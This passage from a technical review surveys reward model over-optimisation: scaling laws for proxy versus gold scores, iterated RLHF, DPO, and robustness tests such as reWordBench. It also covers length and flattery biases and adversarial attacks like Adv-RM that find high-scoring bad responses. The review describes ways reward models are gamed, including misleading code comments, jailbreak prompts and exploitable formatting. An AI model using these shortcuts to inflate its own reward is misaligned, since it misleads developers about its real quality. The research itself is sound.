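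The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 5.9 nats of KL divergence. It correctly predicted the results when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is about 10 nats. However, this sixtyfold increase in n raised d, the square root of the KL divergence, only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them on the later part, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula.

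They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and their extrapolations of it were too low. This is a problem because developers can observe only the proxy score outside a simulation.

### Reward model size and data

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and trained every proxy on 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for all sizes, and only β fell as the reward model grew.

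A modest fall in β matters a lot because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. For illustration, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score reaches its peak of 1.36 at 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79. Gao and colleagues attributed the β term mainly to responses unlike the training data, so they interpreted its decline as a gain in robustness.

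More data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, although the coefficients followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged across model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Larger reward models did not need much less data to improve on chance, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warned that it might be an artefact of their set-up.

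The trends for size and data also appear outside OpenAI's models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports replicating them with Pythia, a family of open language models, and a gold reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for RLHF. The replication needed 25% label noise, because over-optimisation was otherwise hard to see at the best-of-n sample sizes the team could run.

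### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger policy exploits a reward model's errors sooner, but they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

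Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged. The penalised runs just ended at a smaller divergence, so in this experiment the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits each update, so even the runs without a penalty were constrained.

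KL divergence was also a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Developers can therefore infer little about a reinforcement learning run from a KL budget that was safe for best-of-n.

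### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers often collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model before they optimise further. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose that k rounds cover a distance of d/k each, that the distances add up, and that α and β never change. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

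$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

For a fixed total distance, retraining thus adds βd log k, so each further round helps less than the one before. If each round instead runs until its own peak, k rounds give k times the gain of one. That is hard to believe, and the error is probably in the assumption that α and β never change.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. After the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats. After the fourth, they stayed positive even beyond that point, provided that every round restarted from the original policy. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained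 with every method they tried.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula assumes, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. This suggests that a better reward model cannot easily repair a policy that has over-optimised an earlier one. The result does not cleanly refute the formula, because every round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps and could go well past its peak.

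### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy on preference pairs directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the exponential formula for the KL-penalised optimum, with β again the strength of the penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

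The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that contains only the policy. The policy becomes its own reward model. No second model scores new responses during training, so there seems to be nothing to over-optimise.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset on 256 test prompts. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With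 a weak KL constraint, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data and then got worse.

The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest one over-optimised less and showed little or no decline under IPO. In these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model, so the result fits what Gao and colleagues found about reward model size, although it appears to conflict with their finding about policy size.

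Their formula for reinforcement learning also carried over, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well, so these data confirm the hump but not its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probabilities. A policy that produces A and B 49% of the time each has the same loss as one that produces them 1% of the time each and gives C the remaining 98%, although no annotator saw C. In a toy experiment with a small network and a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to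 sequences outside the data. The experiment does not show how much of the decline in the summarisation runs this shift accounts for.

A run's accuracy at classifying preference pairs was of little use in predicting the decline. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had almost no relationship with the win rate, and for IPO the relationship was due entirely to the difference between small and large models. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so verbosity cannot have been the only thing the models exploited.

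### How the gain grows with preference data

The 2022 experiments had found no clean law for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues tested whether the gain grows as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, as the data ceiling in their theory does. The gold reward model was a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

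The training data came from 1,000 prompts users had sent to a public chatbot arena. A fixed policy wrote 600 responses to each, giving 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 in total. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

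The evidence for the square root is much weaker than for the logarithm. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the same variation, which is statistically indistinguishable from the square-root fit, because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over this range. The square root did fit better for the larger proxies when the labels were exact.

Aouad and colleagues also drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. √(log M) then explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, below the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The choice between the two forms matters little for planning. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 under √(log M), and 37% under log M. Growth in √M would add more than 200%.

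The good fit does not confirm the theory behind it. Every test response was new, so any gain came from the reward model's ability to generalise, which the theory largely leaves out. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they are skewed for the four prompts the paper examines in detail. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the variety of prompts may explain as much of the improvement as the number of comparisons does.

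Based on the theory, Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with log M, so ten times as much data would justify 2.3 nats more. They checked their results with best-of-n and with a reweighting of the same 8,192 responses that approximates the KL-penalised optimum, but they did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than either method, and the runs of Wolf and colleagues went past 200 nats, so the figure should not be applied to training.

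### Accurate judges and useful training signals

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally safe to optimise, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found clear exceptions among generative reward models.

Their task was creative writing. For the gold standard, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This model then labelled further pairs for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges named the better story immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Throughout its training, a policy generated new pairs of responses, the judges picked the better response in each pair, and the policy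 learned from those choices through DPO.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy reached a higher peak Elo rating (a score calculated from pairwise contests, as in chess) when it was trained with a judge that answered at once. The uncertainty interval excluded a tie in five of the eight. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the lower peaks.

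Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. Larger policies peaked earlier, an effect the 2022 experiments had not shown. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. These peaks were measured in training steps and the 2022 peaks in KL divergence, so both results could hold if larger policies diverged faster from their starting point. In the 2022 runs, however, the larger policy diverged more slowly.

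### When the gold model is wrong too

All these simulations except the GPT-4 comparison treat the score of one learned model, the gold model, as the true reward and use it to judge another, the proxy. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, including its mistakes, and the two often come from the same family of language models. The simulations cannot detect an error that both models share, because exploiting it raises both scores.

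The distortion is easy to calculate when all errors are independent normal noise. Suppose the gold score is human preference plus an error, the proxy score is the gold score plus a second error, and human preference and the two errors have equal variance. By the shrinkage formula from the section on theory, a response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy will, on average, be 2 points above average on the gold score and 1 point above average on human preference. The improvement measured in the simulation would therefore be twice the real one. If the error shared by the gold and proxy scores grows on unusual responses, the gold score can keep rising after human preference has begun to fall.

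An example from Gao and colleagues shows a gold model making such a mistake. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-n chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, and the gold score correctly fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it chose a long sentence about potholes that let water in and damage vehicles, and the gold score rose to 0.55, higher than for the correct answer. This single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

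Gao and colleagues say their results might not transfer because of the correlation between reward models, among other reasons. They add that their design leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what people actually want. They also think their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the scaling laws might break down for policies that could.

The gold model can also make over-optimisation look worse than it is. Heavily optimised responses are as unusual for the gold model as for the proxy, and it may give them low scores for that reason alone. The summarisation results of Rafailov and colleagues help address this problem because people provided the training labels and GPT-4, which had no part in the training, judged the responses. A decline in scores from a separate judge is unlikely to be caused by a quirk of one gold model, although GPT-4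 has its own biases.

Raychev and colleagues checked their gold model more directly. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size that answered immediately, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage began with the same line, and the gold model still rated them above the stories from the matching run with a reasoning judge. The team then used a much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best outputs of the two kinds of run, on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It chose the stories from the runs with immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, about half, whereas the gold model had rated those runs clearly higher in both settings.

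## Tests that reword or reformat the input

A simulation misses any errors that the gold reward model shares with the proxy. Researchers can also test a reward model without a gold model, by changing a prompt or a response in a way that should not affect which answer is better and checking whether the reward model still ranks the same answer first. This is a standard way to test the robustness of classifiers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used it in *reWordBench* to test ten of the highest-ranked public reward models of late 2024.

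### Twenty-eight alterations

They started from RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." and the rejected one lists three animals: sharks, whales and dolphins. The best reward models of the time ranked about 95% of the pairs in RewardBench correctly, and the team suspected that some of this accuracy came from fitting peculiarities of the collection.

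Ideally, a harmless alteration would leave every score unchanged. Few alterations are perfectly neutral, however, so Wu and colleagues mostly required only that the ranking stay the same. For example, putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but makes it look worse, so a somewhat lower score is reasonable. If both responses are put in quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

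Nine of the 28 alterations apply a fixed template, for example by adding a random Twitter handle, encoding the prompt in a simple cipher, or quoting the chosen response above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Ten imitate noise found in ordinary use, including typos, paraphrases, and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. In the code tests, for example, the team added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one.

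Seven of the ten reward models had scoring heads and between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The other three were generative and had 8 or 70 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the ten models before and after some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Skywork-Reward 8B (scoring head) | InternLM2 20B (scoring head) | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
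| Random Twitter handle added | 92 → 90 | 89 → 88 | 93 → 93 |
| Keyboard typos | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Lookalike letters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Chosen response quoted above the prompt | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Misleading comments in code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Other program appended, never run | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |
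| Answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| One of four jailbreak prompts | 91 → 87 | 87 → 47 | 92 → 89 |

If a reward model cannot interpret its input, its accuracy should drift towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Lookalike letters have roughly this effect. Accuracy falls far below 50% only when a model relies on something that favours the wrong answer. The code comments are the clearest example. When the team put "# bad" on every line of both programs, Skywork-Reward 8B stayed at 93% and Skywork-Critic 70B at 99%. So the mere presence of comments did not harm these two models' accuracy, but a comment praising the wrong program often influenced the choice more than the code did.

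Some alterations damage the text as well as reducing the reward model's accuracy. Converting the ocean example to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", so a lower score would not be surprising. The cipher tests partly measure whether a model can decode the prompt. Neither objection applies to the appended code, because it comes after a return statement and can never run.

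Generative reward models were also affected. The third, a 70-billion-parameter evaluator from Meta, was among the least affected by the code alterations, but one jailbreak prompt cut its accuracy on safety questions from 91% to 8%. It had scored well because it preferred refusals over harmful answers, and the prompt, which was written to stop chatbots from refusing, reversed that preference.

The alterations also changed the models' ranking. Of the seven scoring-head models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer first after 18 of the 28 alterations. A developer who picked the top reward model on the leaderboard would therefore often have picked one that was not the best on slightly different inputs.

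### The answer format in the maths subset

Swapping the answer formats shows how a reward model can score well on a test by relying on the format of a response instead of its correctness. In the maths part of RewardBench, every chosen response uses a typesetting command to box its final answer, and every rejected response gives its answer under the heading "# Answer". One problem asks for an angle in a triangle inscribed in a semicircle. The chosen solution derives 76° and boxes it, while the rejected one mistakes the angle for the right angle and writes 90 under the heading.

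A program that always chose the boxed answer would rank every one of these pairs correctly without doing any mathematics. Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, so that the wrong answer got the box and the right one got the heading, which would make that program rank every pair wrongly. Skywork-Reward 8B's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so swapping the formats reversed the model's ranking for at least 22 in every 100 pairs.

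A simple model gives a rough estimate of the format's effect. Suppose the difference in content between the two solutions contributes c to the gap in their scores, and the box contributes b. The reward model ranks the original pair correctly if c + b is positive, and the swapped pair correctly if c − b is positive. If c is normally distributed across pairs, accuracies of 95% and 73% imply that b is about half a standard deviation of c. By this estimate, accuracy would be about 87% without any difference in format, so the original test overstated the reward model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points, even on a subject with objectively correct answers.

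The artefact in the test data cannot by itself explain why the reward model favours the box. The model must have learned the association from its preference data or from pretraining on text where people box worked solutions. Models learned it to different degrees. InternLM2 20B was unaffected, while a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model lost about 20 points.

### Training for similar scores on paraphrases

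A developer cannot list every harmless change in advance, so Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on one broad kind, paraphrases, and tested it on all 28. They used a dataset in which each response y comes with a quality score s, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write a paraphrase ỹ of every response. The training loss has two parts:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

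The first term pulls the reward model's output towards the given score, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. They set α to 10. For comparison, they trained one reward model without paraphrases and another on data that included each paraphrase as an extra example with the same score.

| RewardBench subset | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty on score differences |
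|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between the responses, the penalty cut the average drop in accuracy on altered inputs from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise on altered ones. On Safety, accuracy fell on both kinds of input, which the team attributed to the lack of safety examples in the training data. They also argued that accuracy on altered inputs is the better measure of quality, because a model that had memorised RewardBench would score 100% on the original pairs.

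The penalty helped least against paraphrasing, where one would expect it to help most. The drop that paraphrasing caused on Chat Hard shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop from all other alterations shrank from 17.1 to 8.9. One possible reason is that the training data included paraphrased responses but not paraphrased prompts, whereas the test included both. Another is that the penalty makes scores less sensitive to every change in wording, including some that matter, since a reward model could satisfy it perfectly by giving every response the same score.

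The more robust reward model was also somewhat better at choosing responses. Wu and colleagues used it for best-of-n with n = 64 and fine-tuned a policy on the responses it selected. A judge model preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for best-of-n and 52% for fine-tuning, on samples of 100 to 250 pairs. The 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. The judge model had also written the paraphrases, so the reward model may have learned some of the judge's preferences as well as robustness.

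### Length, flattery and style

Length remains the best-documented shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that longer responses appear too often among the chosen responses in preference datasets.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found that biases towards length, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts) and overconfidence persisted despite repeated attempts to fix them. They also found two biases that earlier work had not described. Reward models favoured the styles of particular language models, and the order of the answers affected the result.

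Rewording a response rarely reveals whether a reward model favours flattery, because a flattering answer is still flattering when paraphrased. A test for flattery has to change the user's stated opinion but not the facts, then check whether the reward model's preferred answer also changes. This matters in practice because flattery has reached a released product (see the section on deployed models).

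Rubrics still reward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues of training with rubric scores, in which criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer responses to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but length had no such relationship with meeting the criteria that require something to be absent. A policy can therefore raise its score by including more content, and it loses little for padding.

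Fein and colleagues classify these biases by whether a linear intervention, which adjusts the reward model's internal state along a fixed direction, can correct them. For those it can correct, they propose a change to the trained reward model that needs few labelled examples. They report that this change reduces the targeted biases without lowering the quality of the scores, but it does not remove the others.

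*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that removing one shortcut can make the others worse when a reward model relies on several correlated shortcuts, each carrying some information about quality. Correcting such a model for length redirects the optimisation, most likely towards flattery and expressed confidence.

The normal model from the section on theory shows a simple version of this effect. Suppose that a reward model adds up quality, length and flattery with equal weight, and that the three vary independently with variance 1 among the starting policy's responses. Optimising to a KL divergence of K raises each of them by √(2K/3). If the developer removes length from the score and optimises to the same KL divergence, quality and flattery each rise by √K, which is 22% more. If the developer instead keeps the KL coefficient β fixed, flattery rises by the same amount as when length was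 in the score, and the run ends at a smaller KL divergence. Whether removing length increases flattery therefore depends on how the developer decides when to stop.

### Preferences inherited from the backbone

Other biases come from the language model that a reward model is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

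The team extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. They compared two groups of words that psychologists had already classified. Agency words concern individual achievement, like "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, like "friends" and "love". When prompts asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when prompts asked for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

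The difference is relative. Both Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

To trace the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the same words. Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions showed the same split. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right, using the relation behind DPO, in which the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities acts as a reward. The formula then answers the question of which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Because raw ratios exaggerate tokens that neither model would ever produce, they weighted each one by the average of its two probabilities:

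$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

When the team trained its own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared, and it persisted when the team varied the source and amount of preference data. This fits how reward models learn, since training starts from the backbone's hidden states and the preference loss constrains only the comparisons in the data. Few annotators compare "love" with "freedom", so the backbone's original associations largely remain on such questions.

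One-word answers are unusual inputs for a reward model, as Lambert's unfinished sentences about the dog showed, and the ten-model comparison covers only scores, not policies trained on them. This kind of bias also has no correct value, because the question of what is the greatest thing ever has no true answer. But a reward model can pass every paraphrase test and still have the bias, since it can consistently prefer freedom over love however the question is worded.

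### Hidden states that spread out during training

Hong and colleagues looked for the cause of poor generalisation in the shape of the loss. A score is the product of three factors, the length of the weight vector w, the length of the hidden state h and the cosine of the angle ψ between them:

$$r(x,y)=\|w\|\cdot\|h(x,y)\|\cdot\cos\psi$$

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gaps between scores. The length of w hardly changes from its initial value of about 1, so the wider gaps must come from the hidden states, whose lengths, or norms, spread out as training proceeds. On unfamiliar responses the norms fall in a different range, and the scores change with them.

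Three alternative losses test this explanation. One that pushes scores further apart gave consistently lower accuracy than the standard loss. A second, which stops rewarding a gap once it is wide enough, sometimes gave higher accuracy. The third, which divides out the size of the scores, gave lower accuracy in every test, so their size must carry some useful information too.

Their own remedy adds a penalty to the loss, the square of the average score in a training batch B:

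$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)^2$$

Hong and colleagues say that this penalty restrains extreme scores, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. Differentiating the formula above gives every response in the batch the same gradient, proportional to the batch's average score, so a pair with scores of +100 and −100 adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty does restrain the average score of a pair, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free to vary from prompt to prompt. The measured spread of the norms did shrink, so the method may work for a somewhat different reason from the one given.

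With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and the strongest penalty, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences, rose from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy part fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Hong and colleagues defend this trade-off by citing the benchmark's creators, who found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

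They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning, using a medium penalty for the reward model. On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare responses and corrects for the advantage of length, the policy's win rate was 9.02%, against 8.41% with the standard reward model and 2.59% before reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract reports a 7% improvement over the standard reward model, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points. The penalty had a much larger effect on length, reducing the average response from 2,180 units to 1,337, so the policy did at least as well with far less text.

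### Teaching the reward model what should matter

Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts from the qualities that make an answer good, whereas most remedies for shortcuts start from a list of shortcuts. A language model lists these qualities for a given question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make one quality better or worse and tries to leave everything else unchanged. The reward model learns to prefer the better version in each pair.

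A rewrite that adds accuracy may also add length, so these pairs could teach the very shortcut they are meant to remove. Crome therefore reuses pairs of answers with an unrelated question. If two answers about photosynthesis appear under a question about tax, neither is relevant, and the reward model should score them equally even if one is longer and better organised. The loss for such a tie is

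$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference in scores. It is lowest when Δ is 0, at 0.69. A gap of 2 points in either direction raises it to 1.13. The training set keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was uncertain or wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, a 2024 method that also adds artificial pairs. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and the Bradley-Terry loss, average accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% for standard training, 83.5% for RRM and 85.5% for Crome. The gain over RRM came mainly from safety, where Crome scored 10.9 points higher, while on Chat Hard it scored 3.3 points lower. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly reached 87.8%, against 82.5% for RRM.

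Wu and colleagues had not released their altered inputs, so the team rebuilt 23 of the alterations from the description. The direct-comparison version of Crome did best on 21 of them. Its accuracy fell by 19.78% relative to unaltered inputs, and RRM's fell by a similar amount, 21.54%. In a second experiment, in which a smaller language model wrote the rewrites, Crome was 3.2 points more accurate than RRM on altered inputs and 2.6 points more accurate on unaltered ones, so most of its advantage was higher accuracy in general and only a little was extra resistance to the alterations. Standard training lost clearly more accuracy than either method.

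In best-of-n selection, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to the standard reward model's in 28% of cases at n = 4 and 45% at n = 32, and preferred the standard model's choice in 14% and 22%. At both values of n, Crome won 67% of the comparisons that were not ties, so its lead grew only because ties became less common. The results are good evidence that Crome selects better responses. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the steady gains at larger n as a sign of robustness to rare shortcuts, but the results are no evidence that Crome's advantage increases under stronger selection.

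### Alterations chosen in advance

People chose all of these alterations before looking at any particular reward model. Wu and colleagues did not train anything to find a model's weak points, and they expect that alterations learned for one model would cause larger drops. Training a policy against a reward model is close to learning such alterations, and the errors the policy finds may be as rare as the one bad response in 10,000 from the section on theory. A fixed test can easily miss errors that rare. Rewording the test's responses in 28 ways adds inputs, but they all stay close to the originals.

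Comparing rankings also hides errors that affect both responses equally. Suppose that ending any response with a Twitter handle raises its score by 1 point. Adding the handle to both responses leaves their ranking unchanged, so the reward model passes the test. But a policy that optimises the score can add the handle to all of its responses to gain the extra point. Wu and colleagues also recorded the scores, which reveal more than the rankings. Some alterations that barely affected accuracy changed the scores drastically.

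The trials that tested for better selection put only light optimisation pressure on the reward models. Best-of-64 sampling corresponds to 3.2 nats of KL divergence and best-of-32 to 2.5, far less than reinforcement learning can reach. A statistical audit can estimate more exactly how often a given kind of change flips a ranking, but someone still has to choose the change. Attacks that search for errors don't need this, because they use the reward model's scores to guide the search.

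## Attacks that search for high-scoring bad responses

An attack on a reward model needs a way to find responses with high scores and a reason to believe that those responses are bad. Reinforcement learning can find high-scoring responses. Showing that they are bad is harder, because a response that scores well may be good, and asking people to check every candidate is slow and expensive. Published attacks differ mainly in how they show that responses are bad without having people check every one.

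### Responses on which two reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model as the check. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to maximise

$$r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y)$$

where r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, r₂ is the score from the other one, and λ is greater than 1. The policy earns this reward only if r₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. It therefore learns to write responses that score better than usual on the target and terribly on the other reward model.

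The team first tried this in a simulation like those of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and two 8-billion-parameter proxies that differed only in the order of their training data. Under the team's strict rule, an attack succeeds if the target scores the response above average but the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time, while TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, never did. The team also trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and only 1.3% of its responses met the strict rule.

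According to Bukharin and colleagues, the over-optimised policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Training hard against the reward model did not lead the policy to that model's worst errors, at least within the 150 steps of that run.

The team then attacked three of the top reward models on RewardBench, two of them from Nvidia, where most of the team worked. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced a response. Two language models also judged the pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the response the reward model scored lower.

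| Target | Adv-RM (people) | Over-optimised policy (people) | TextFooler (people) | Adv-RM (DeepSeek-R1) | Adv-RM (Llama 405B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 100 | 20 | 20 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 24 | 13 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79 | 18 | 18 | 76 | 82 |

Bukharin and colleagues claim success rates of over 80%, which roughly fits the human verdicts. The exception is the 24% rate based on Llama 405B's verdicts. A language model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped, which lowers the rate. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the adversarial responses fool language-model judges too. Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter target come from the same model family and may share a weakness, although nobody tested this.

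The reward models had different weaknesses, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. Skywork-Reward gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between reward models indicates poor quality only when it is large, which matters for the ensembles discussed later.

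### Retraining on the attacks

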